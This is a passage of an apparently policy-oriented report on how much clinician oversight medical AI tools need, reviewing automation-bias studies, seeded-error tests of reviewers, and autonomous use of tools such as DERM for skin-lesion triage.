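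The safe dose of gentamicin depends on the patient's weight and kidney function, so the prescriber needs to see both, with the date of the kidney test. Under standard 19, the company should quantify how much missing data the product tolerates. An assessor could ask whether the product still recommends a dose when the latest kidney result is four days old. The hospital also needs a pharmacist whom the prescriber can reach before the dose is due.

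### Where two reasonable assessors would differ

Suppose that, per million unreviewed outputs, the worklist software would wrongly delay 1,000 urgent scans, seriously harming ten patients, and the dosing software would recommend eight dangerous overdoses, seriously harming four. An assessor who multiplies likelihood by severity would consider the worklist software more dangerous because it would seriously harm more patients. An assessor who considers how bad a single failure is would worry more about the dosing software, because half of the overdoses would cause serious harm, compared with one in 100 of the delays.

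NICE's wording supports both. NICE says oversight should be proportionate to "the level of risk", which normally combines likelihood and severity, but mentions only consequences when explaining where higher levels of oversight may be needed.

The rule leaves out whether a mistake can be reversed. If an urgent scan is wrongly put at the bottom of the list and someone notices after an hour, the patient has lost an hour, but an injection can't be taken back. An assessor who gives this a lot of weight would want a clinician to check every gentamicin dose, while one who gives it less might accept a check only on doses outside the usual range. Checking only unusual doses has an advantage, because a pharmacist who has approved 200 ordinary doses in a row may stop looking closely. But it would miss a dose that is within the usual range and still far too high for a patient with failing kidneys.

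The assessors could even disagree about the app, because NICE doesn't specify whether the risk is to one patient or to everyone who uses the product. One assessor might rate the risk low because most errors in general advice are mild. Another might point out that 50,000 people read the same sentence, so even a small chance of harm to each could mean that several patients with infections see a doctor too late.

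Assessors should record likelihood, severity and reversibility separately, with the source of each estimate, so that a committee can see which of them people disagree about. A pilot could show how often the software delays urgent scans, but it can't determine how much worse permanent deafness is than a six-hour wait.

### The case for a clinician in every decision

Some organisations hold that a clinician must be involved even when the risk is low. In October 2025, the WMA's general assembly adopted a statement endorsing a "physician-in-the-loop", which requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect clinical care.

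Taken literally, this would rule out the worklist software, because the new order affects patients before any doctor confirms it. It could also conflict with diabetic eye screening in England, where the graders need not be doctors. But the WMA also accepts that AI may work independently in "specific, well-defined tasks", under human accountability. It doesn't name the tasks or explain how independent work is compatible with review of every output. Perhaps it means steps such as measuring a tumour, where a doctor sees the result before acting on it, but a manufacturer could equally argue that clearing normal X-rays qualifies.

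In June 2026, the AMA adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Its billing taxonomy includes a class for software that starts an action unless a physician intervenes, though the taxonomy describes services without endorsing them. A 2026 resolution for the AMA also quotes the association's general guidance that oversight should be proportionate to potential harm. These positions are compatible if a physician always makes the decision and the risk determines how closely she checks the software first. According to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), the AMA will also work on standards for validating and explaining decision-support tools, so that physicians can evaluate what the tools show them.

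Healthcare providers seem to share this preference. Saboury, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine*, cite a survey in which respondents emphasised the need for a physician in the loop. Doctors and their associations benefit from keeping doctors in charge, but their argument should still be judged on its merits.

The World Health Organization (WHO) sets a looser requirement. The Asian Development Bank (ADB) summarises WHO's principle on autonomy as requiring humans to remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* summarises the guidance as requiring professionals to retain "meaningful oversight" of clinical decisions that AI supports. A hospital arguably controls its software if it audits it every week and can switch it off, but a doctor who signs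 every output without reading it arguably doesn't. WHO's principle therefore rules out AI that nobody supervises, but an assessor can't use it to work out the minimum oversight a particular tool needs.

The best argument for involving a clinician in every decision is that someone is then responsible for it. A patient who goes deaf after an overdose can ask the doctor who prescribed the dose to explain why. The doctor can answer for the decision even if doctors rarely catch the software's errors, so poor detection rates don't directly refute the argument.

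Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that clinicians can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures hidden in the AI. This is close to the "liability sink" that the UK's National Commission described. They also quote Green's 2022 argument that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies legitimise faulty algorithms. Green would rely on institutional oversight instead. A doctor can fairly be held responsible for a dose only if she had the information and time to judge it, so the argument from responsibility requires the same six parts as the argument from safety.

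### What patients and the public want

The patients and members of the public who wanted a clinician's check had chosen to respond to the National Commission's call for evidence, whereas Townsend and colleagues selected their participants. Between September and December 2024, the researchers interviewed 20 people in the UK or had them complete long questionnaires. Of the 20, 17 said they belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group.

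The participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all of them had concerns about harm, including a loss of human autonomy, alienation and lower standards of care. They saw responsibility as shared but placed it mainly with regulators, which is hard to reconcile with holding the individual doctor responsible for every output.

The study did not test how much oversight people want. Townsend and colleagues selected participants for the variety of their views, so the results can't show how common any view is. Their example was DAISY, a system that some of them had helped to develop. In DAISY, a practitioner approves or rejects the findings. A participant who was comfortable with this might object to the same system without the practitioner.

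Townsend and colleagues also cite a UK government report that found the public wants more governance of AI in areas it considers riskier or more complex, such as healthcare. This gives proportionality some public support, but the comparison is between healthcare and other sectors, so it doesn't show that people would accept less oversight for a lymphoedema app than for gentamicin dosing.

The WMA would give patients a more direct say by letting them, where feasible, refuse AI and ask for an assessment by humans only. A screening programme could do this for a few patients by sending their photographs to a human grader. If a third of patients asked, the programme would need to keep many of the graders whose time the software was meant to save. The number of refusals would also show what patients choose when they have a real alternative.

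### Whether oversight can fall as evidence grows

Kandikatla and Radeljić propose a human in the loop for high- and medium-risk AI and a human on the loop for low-risk AI. They have not tested whether this reduces errors, and Kandikatla works for a software company. One of their examples also shows how the method can miss errors. For software that detects diabetic eye disease, they recommend that a physician review its findings to avoid false positives. If the physician reviews only the positive findings, nobody checks the patients whom the software wrongly classifies as healthy.

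Another view is that oversight can be lightened once a tool has shown good results, much as in the National Commission's staged authorisation. This is a natural extension of proportionality if likelihood counts as part of risk. If the dosing software makes dangerous errors much less often than expected, the risk is lower, so oversight should be too. People who judge risk only by the severity of a single failure have no reason to agree, because an overdose is just as bad when it is rare.

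This takes a lot of evidence. If software makes no dangerous errors in *n* independent cases, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below roughly 3 in *n*. After 3,000 doses without a dangerous error, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 such doses, or 100 years in a hospital that gives 3,000 a year. Hospitals could pool their results, but only if they used the same version on similar patients. For critical uses, NICE's standard 14 suggests that evaluators should accept less uncertainty about performance, which makes the task harder.

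The evidence also has to cover what the software recommended rather than what patients received, because prescribers may have corrected the dangerous doses. The hospital therefore has to log each recommendation before anyone changes it, and someone has to judge afterwards which changes were right. A major update to the model would make much of this evidence outdated.

Reductions in oversight can be hard to reverse, because prescribers who no longer calculate doses may lose the ability to notice a wrong one. That is a good reason to reduce oversight in small steps. A hospital could stop checking doses for patients with stable, normal kidney function, where errors are easiest to rule out, and keep the prescriber's check for everyone else. It would also need to decide in advance the error rate, measured in a sample of the unchecked doses, at which it would reinstate the check.

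## Whether a reviewing clinician catches the system's errors

A hospital that makes prescribers check every gentamicin dose an AI system recommends relies on them to notice wrong doses. Even if the hospital's procedures name the prescriber, and she can see the patient's kidney results and reject any dose, she may still approve an overdose. For this reason, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as effective when it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

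Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can be effective. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for instance when software can't grade a blurred retinal photograph. Error detection is harder because the person has to notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, where the person rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones so reliably that the person and the system together outperform either alone. A prescriber who checks doses needs at least error detection, since a wrong dose usually looks the same as a right one.

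### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, a distinction that *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits to Mosier and colleagues. In a commission error, a person gives up a correct judgement because the machine's output contradicts it. For example, a radiologist might report a collapsed lung that she would have ruled out if the software had not marked one. In an omission error, a person misses something that the machine did not flag, such as a collapsed lung on an X-ray that the software left unmarked.

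Clinicians can also err by dismissing correct output, and frequent false alarms encourage this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a narrative review, describes an independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used at hundreds of US hospitals. About 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A nurse who ignored every alert would be right about seven times in eight, but about one in eight of the ignored alerts would be for a patient with sepsis. Staff who see alerts one patient at a time would struggle to work out either the false alert rate or the share of cases missed.

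Reducing one of these faults can make the other worse. Telling hospital staff to distrust the software may protect some patients from its mistakes, but staff may also dismiss its correct warnings about other patients.

Rare errors are especially hard to catch, because vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, as Sánchez notes. Suppose software marks 860 scans as normal and is wrong about five of them. A radiologist who re-reads them all will see 171 normal scans for every missed case, and may go days without finding one. If an update halves the misses, she has to read twice as many scans to find each one, which makes her job more monotonous.

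Time pressure may matter too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts used AI support to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI across a 25% threshold, moving from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. Under time pressure, they abandoned correct judgements about as often as without it (roughly 7% of assessments), but their estimates seemed to end up further from the truth. This second finding is tentative because too little data remained after filtering for more than descriptive statistics.

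### Clinicians given wrong advice on purpose

Researchers usually test whether clinicians catch a system's errors by inserting errors into its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and left the recommendations unaltered for the other half.

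In a trial of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course, those given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The course did not make these physicians immune to bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from physicians not receiving good advice in three cases rather than being misled by bad advice.

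Sánchez considers a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest evidence of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Real products are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's care depended on the ratings, so the drop in practice could be quite different.

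Experience seems to help, but how much depends on the task. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) on 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. With 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that seniority protects against false alarms. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still got over half of the cases wrong when they received wrong advice.

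These studies all concern wrong suggestions, but a smaller experiment, also in Sánchez's review, tested what happens when the software fails to flag a cancer. Ten NHS breast-screening readers each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. There were only ten readers, and the test set contained far more AI errors than they would meet in practice. But if the result holds up, a hospital can't use a reader's performance without AI to predict how many of the cancers the AI misses she will catch when using it.

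Showing clinicians the reasons for an output does not reliably help them catch its errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI cut the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. The problem is not unique to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians did about equally badly with the same wrong advice whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

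*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary care, is more reassuring. It compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell them apart, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. Similar notes do not show that the physicians would have noticed a mistake, but they suggest that clinicians in real consultations may defer to AI less than volunteers do when working through written cases.

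### Clinicians with and without AI

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that looks up and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

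With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The physicians did not accept everything CORA suggested, but they ended with a wrong answer in more than a third of each kind of disagreement.

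Physicians who thought that no source supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought that a source did support it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random, so the more convincing ones may have come with harder questions. Even so, showing sources is a poor guarantee that a reviewer will catch the software's errors, because a wrong answer can come with a source that looks relevant.

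CORA's results compare physicians with and without AI, which is the right comparison for judging AI as an aid. Judging the physician as a safeguard requires comparing the physician using AI with the AI alone, and that evidence is less favourable to physicians. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

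Later trials have been more favourable to AI as an aid. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians working with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone in either trial. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusion from a meta-analysis in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, though they call the evidence highly uncertain.

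The trials undermine the assumption that a physician who reviews a model's diagnosis necessarily improves it. They don't justify removing the physician from hospitals, because in a written case someone has already examined the patient and set down the findings in order. A physician at the bedside can notice that the patient's account has changed since the morning, which a model that only reads the case can't do.

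Another limitation is that even a large trial of an accurate tool may contain few AI errors for clinicians to catch. In a randomised crossover trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 observations with AI support, and 9.1% of these changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one. But the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 observations (2.3%), and only these can show whether pathologists catch its errors. An assessor should ask for the results on those 120 separately.

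*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The gap may reflect automation bias, or the children whom the AI misdiagnoses may also be harder for clinicians to diagnose. Clinicians' results for the same children without AI would help separate the two explanations.

### Skill after months of using AI

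The best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the procedure. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

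AI may not have caused the drop of six percentage points in three months, though the drop would be alarming if it did. The study was not randomised, and the patients who had colonoscopies without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. The season or other changes at the centres could also have contributed. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of skill loss and treats this study as an early signal.

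The study measured how endoscopists performed with the software switched off, which is slightly different from how well they oversee it. Performance without the software matters if the system fails or a doctor moves to a hospital that lacks it. It is still unknown whether the endoscopists also became worse at spotting the adenomas that working software misses. A hospital could check for this by testing its staff before it introduces a tool and again a year later, on cases with and without the software's output.

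### What 140 studies measured

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review in *npj Digital Medicine*, mapped research published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of 17,463 records screened, it included 140 studies in which people and AI worked together on a healthcare task, and it excluded fully autonomous AI. Most of the studies (88) were about interpreting diagnostic tests.

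Of the 140 studies, 121 (86%) reported positive findings, but the outcomes included user acceptance as well as accuracy and speed, so a study could count as positive because clinicians liked the software. Many studies took place in controlled settings, and few followed patients to see whether their health improved. Strong and colleagues did not assess the studies' risk of bias, and they think the evidence probably over-represents positive results.

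The studies are much less informative about oversight. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so only about half could show what the clinician added. Of the 57 studies that measured clinicians' trust in the AI, 41 used self-reports, 17 measured behaviour such as overrides, and only 6 tested whether clinicians trusted the AI more when it was right. A radiologist who says in a survey that she views the software critically may still accept nearly all of its errors.

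Strong and colleagues found that clinicians accepted incorrect recommendations in some studies. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected. Of 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these helped, and 22 reported that the format mattered and that some formats encouraged over-reliance. Few studies mentioned skill loss, and none evaluated it systematically over time.

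Only 11 studies covered software that drafts documents for a person to sign. Strong and colleagues warn against grouping these with diagnostic studies, because the person is checking finished text and can start approving it passively. Checking also takes effort that measures of time saved can miss.

Of the 27 studies that discussed accountability, 13 said that the clinician remains responsible. But researchers seldom included accountability or patient safety in their main evaluation. An HTA body will therefore find plenty of published support for making clinicians responsible, but far less evidence on whether they can do what this responsibility requires.

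### An invented example with 1,000 patients

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the software finds 45 of them. It also flags 95 healthy patients, so it marks 140 patients as positive and 860 as negative.

In one hospital, a reviewer sees every case. She catches two of the five patients the system missed but wrongly overturns one of its 45 correct findings, so her review finds one more patient overall. She also dismisses 60 of the false alarms and raises ten new ones.

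At another hospital, a reviewer sees only the 140 positive results. The five patients the system missed are all among the negatives, so she can't catch them, however skilled she is. She too overturns one correct finding and clears 60 false alarms.

| | Software alone | Reviewer sees every case | Reviewer sees only positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 0 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Patients with the disease found | 45 | 46 | 44 |
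| Patients with the disease missed | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| False alarms remaining | 95 | 45 | 35 |
| Overrides | None | 73 | 61 |
| Overrides that were right | None | 62 (85%) | 60 (98%) |

The second reviewer may well be worth having. If every positive result leads to a biopsy, she spares 60 healthy people an unnecessary one. But the hospital can't claim that she guards against missed disease, because it misses one more patient with her than without her. Her overrides are right 98% of the time, compared with 85% for the reviewer who sees everything, so an assessor who judged the two by how often their overrides were right would wrongly choose her as the better protection against missed disease.

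The first reviewer caught two of the five patients the software missed, close to the 39% that the NHS readers managed on cancers their AI had missed. At the 71% those readers achieved without AI, she would have caught three or four. Hiding the software's result until she has read the scan might bring her closer to that rate, but she would then have 1,000 full readings to do. Whether the extra patients justify this depends partly on the price of her time.

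### Checklist items and tests of oversight

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether oversight meets Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist with items such as whether the overseer knows about the tendency to over-trust AI, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can test whether the overseer detects and corrects bad outputs.

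Checklist items are easy to verify and to compare between products. A missing item can also reveal a real fault, such as a system that the user has no way to stop. But the items cover the conditions for good oversight, not its results. The physicians in the Pakistani trial would have passed the item on training. Langer and colleagues add that such a list could grow indefinitely, with items on the overseer's skills, shift length and so on. They argue that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it had already done as the best possible option.

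In a test, staff would oversee the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the right ones. Researchers could also compare several designs, such as different kinds of explanation. This takes expertise in psychology and user studies, which small companies may lack. The results might not apply to another hospital, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after software updates or changes of staff. Langer and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not try out either method.

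They suggest combining the two, for instance by adding a test when the checklist gives no clear result. This seems too lenient, because a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong about whether the reviewer catches errors. It would be better to require a test whenever the case for a tool depends on a clinician catching its serious errors. The gentamicin software would need one, but the lymphoedema app, whose articles are fixed, would not. Hill and colleagues' proposal to appraise the human and the AI together would also need the figures from such a test.

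The table lists four possible measures. A seeded error is a wrong output that researchers plant among ordinary ones.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of seeded errors | Planted errors the reviewer corrects, divided by all planted errors | Reviewers who know about the test may look harder than usual |
| Wrong overrides | Correct outputs she changes, divided by all correct outputs | A small test may contain too few correct outputs to reveal them |
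| Override rate | All overrides, divided by all outputs she reviews | A low rate fits both excellent software and an inattentive reviewer |
| Accuracy of overrides | Right overrides, divided by all overrides | It leaves out every error she failed to notice |

The first two measures matter most, and an assessor needs both, because a reviewer who rejected every output would detect all the seeded errors but also reject every correct output. Hospitals can easily get the override rate from their logs, but to calculate the accuracy of overrides they need someone to establish the right answer in each case.

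Seeding errors in old cases with a known diagnosis avoids the risk of harming a patient if the reviewer misses one. The hospital's own staff should read these cases at their normal speed during normal shifts, because a rested volunteer in a quiet room has a much easier task than a radiologist at the end of a night shift. The seeded errors should include the most harmful kind. For diagnostic software, this usually means including some missed diagnoses as well as false alarms.

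The number of seeded errors affects how precisely a test can estimate a reviewer's detection rate. If she catches 8 out of 10, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. In the invented example, the software misses five patients per 1,000, so a hospital would need 20,000 patients to collect 100 natural misses. Planting 100 among a few hundred old cases is much quicker, but it makes errors far more common than they are in practice, and reviewers may become suspicious. Such a test is better evidence of whether staff can recognise an error than of whether they would still be looking for one after three weeks without any.

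Researchers can use the same design to test remedies. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases, three of which contained planted errors. The researchers randomly assigned some of the physicians to receive a nudge intended to reduce automation bias. A manufacturer that claims its warning message keeps users alert could test that claim in the same way.

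### "Human in the loop" as reassurance

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests safety without establishing it. They compare its use to greenwashing, where a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. The phrase fits a remotely operated robot, which sends sensor data to a person and receives her instructions. In most decision systems, they say, the person has no such way to send instructions back. A clinician who receives a copy of every triage decision is "in the loop" because she is informed, but she may have no control over what happens to the patient. Wilson and colleagues would ask anyone who uses the phrase what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

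A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. By this standard, the combination did worse in tasks that involved making decisions and where the AI was better than the people, but it did better where the people were better than the AI. Not all the studies were about healthcare, but if the pattern applies to medicine, clinical review could become less useful as software improves. The standard is demanding, though, because a radiologist could do better with AI than she did before and the combination would still count as a failure if the AI alone did better.

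This criticism has a good answer, at least for some tasks. Strong and colleagues found the clearest benefits where AI helps with a specific, well-defined step and the clinician keeps the final decision. Randomised trials in colonoscopy and breast screening also found that clinicians detected more with AI. Sánchez suggests that this is because the AI's output is easy to check in these tasks. An endoscopist only has to look at the box that software draws around a possible adenoma, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis for a patient with six symptoms takes about as much thought as making the diagnosis. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results so far.

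Clinician review works best for false alarms. An endoscopist can dismiss a box the software has drawn around a bubble in a second, but an adenoma it missed has no box, so she has to find it without help. Colonoscopy trials show that endoscopists find more adenomas overall with the software, but not that they reliably catch the ones it misses.

A clinician's review might protect better against misses if she formed her own opinion before seeing the output, a practice Strong and colleagues recommend encouraging. However, Liu and colleagues' analysis of studies of clinicians working with AI, whose abstract Fitton reposted in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found greater benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output at the same time. Those benefits are in overall performance, so a hospital that relies on a clinician to catch misses may reasonably accept a smaller average gain to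 get a more independent check.

An independent first opinion gives only partial protection. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered before they saw CORA's answer, but when CORA was wrong they still gave up more than a third of their correct answers. A recorded first opinion does, however, show where the clinician's answer differed from the software's, so the hospital can send those cases to a second clinician before anyone acts on them.

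## Tools that act without a clinician reviewing each case

If clinicians miss many of a system's errors, a health service may reasonably ask whether they need to review every case. DERM, software from Skin Analytics, checks photographs of skin lesions for cancer. In England, NICE allows hospitals, under certain conditions, to discharge some patients from an urgent cancer pathway based on its assessment alone.

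### Skin lesions on the urgent cancer pathway

GPs refer people with suspicious lesions to a pathway that should confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days. Only about 6% of these patients have skin cancer, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Hospital staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and the DERM software assesses the image. If DERM labels the lesion cancerous or precancerous, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely. If it labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result with advice on when to seek help. A hospital can have a health professional check the benign results first, which NICE calls a second read, or act on them without a check.

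NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases from the pathway. In autonomous use, no dermatologist would see those patients' lesions.

NICE's committee considered two studies that compared DERM, working alone, with dermatologists. The dermatologists judged photographs (teledermatology) in one study and saw patients in person in the other. Specificity here is the share of cancer-free lesions that the test clears.

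| Comparison | Sensitivity, DERM | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, DERM | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teledermatology | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Face to face | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

Neither study tested whether DERM was equivalent to the dermatologists. In the teledermatology study, DERM's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 84.7% to 98.1%. The committee concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, which is a weaker claim than saying it is as good. The company also reported 97% sensitivity from NHS services, but only 27,747 of the 85,955 lesions in its data had the final outcomes and recent software version needed for the calculation.

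NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), recommended more research before the NHS used DERM, an AI tool for assessing skin lesions. After objections, a resolution panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's process for early value assessments, which allow promising products into use while evidence accumulates. The committee had accepted that DERM would not miss more cancers than a dermatologist, that it could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists among eligible lesions, and that there were ways to reduce the risks. Under the early value rules, those findings supported use, so NICE changed the recommendation. The reversal came from the decision rule and not from new accuracy data, so other HTA bodies should be careful about citing it as proof that autonomous use is safe.

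NICE's final guidance of May 2025 allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence. A professional must review the cases of people with black or brown skin. For everyone else, NICE requires regular monitoring and lists a professional's review among the protocols to use "when necessary". NHS England suggests that hospitals consider starting with a second read and moving to autonomous use "once there is local confidence". It does not say how many cases or what error rate should justify that confidence.

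The manufacturer, Skin Analytics, reads these conditions loosely. On its page *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the company describes NICE's steps to reduce risk as guidance that hospitals can consider locally, and says that only the company has to generate evidence. On this reading, a hospital could use DERM autonomously without contributing any data on the patients it discharges.

NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged, but it revised the research it expects. In its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), NICE now asks for separate data on DERM used autonomously and DERM used with a professional's review. This is an improvement, because pooled results would hide what the reviewer contributes. In the same update, NICE downgraded the comparison of DERM's accuracy with teledermatology from "essential" evidence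 to evidence that supports a decision. NICE considers the existing indirect evidence good. But the case for removing the dermatologist depends on DERM being about as accurate, so this seems the wrong comparison to make optional.

### What second readers found

A hospital in North West England kept the second read when it introduced DERM in November 2024, which showed what the readers caught. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions. Dermatologists remotely reviewed 311 lesions for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis. They discharged 231 and called in 80, of which 35 were biopsied. Four were cancers that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do.

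The hospital therefore needed about 78 remote reviews and 20 clinic visits to find each extra cancer. DERM had labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a precancerous change. Those patients saw a dermatologist, but they might have had to wait in a service that gave this label low priority.

Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. Four cancers at one hospital are too few to give a reliable rate. The 231 discharged lesions had no biopsy, so the study can't show how many cancers both DERM and the reviewer missed.

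An earlier evaluation at two NHS trusts was more favourable. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) found no patient who left the pathway after a DERM assessment and later returned with cancer in the same lesion. But according to NICE, second readers in that study overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed, so the patients who went home had usually passed two checks. The count also leaves out any patient with cancer who did not return to the same service before the study ended.

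### Eye disease and chest X-rays

In diabetic eye screening, the UK's screening committee wanted more research on automated grading, while Scotland has used a rule-based grader for years. Elsewhere, services have gone further because they have few specialists. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) describe AI in sub-Saharan Africa that gives patients results with no mandatory review. A validation study in Zambia found that software identified referable diabetic eye disease acceptably well, and Brown and Yamoah report that health facilities then began using it clinically. They say that neither the study nor later documentation covers whether patients knew that software had graded their photographs, or whether they could ask a person to check.

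CAD4TB scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. In two groups of patients in Tanzania, it had an area under the curve of 0.84. If someone picked one patient with tuberculosis and one without at random, the software would give the higher score to the one with tuberculosis 84% of the time. An assessor can't tell from this figure how many patients the software would miss, because that depends on the score at which a programme sends people for further tests. With a lower cut-off, the programme misses fewer patients but sends more healthy people for testing.

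Programmes use this software where no trained reader is available, so the comparator may be an unread X-ray or no X-ray at all. An HTA body could sensibly accept a higher error rate in that setting than it would for a hospital with radiologists on duty.

Results for tuberculosis are of little use in assessing software that signs off normal chest X-rays in such a hospital. A patient with an early lung tumour can have a correct negative result for tuberculosis, but her X-ray isn't normal. To sign off an X-ray as normal, the software has to rule out everything a radiologist would have reported, including findings the ordering doctor wasn't looking for. An assessor would need the software's misses broken down by condition, because a thousand missed old rib fractures matter less than a few missed tumours. The assessor would also need the share of X-rays signed off, because a manufacturer can make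 the error rate look excellent by clearing only the easiest few.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

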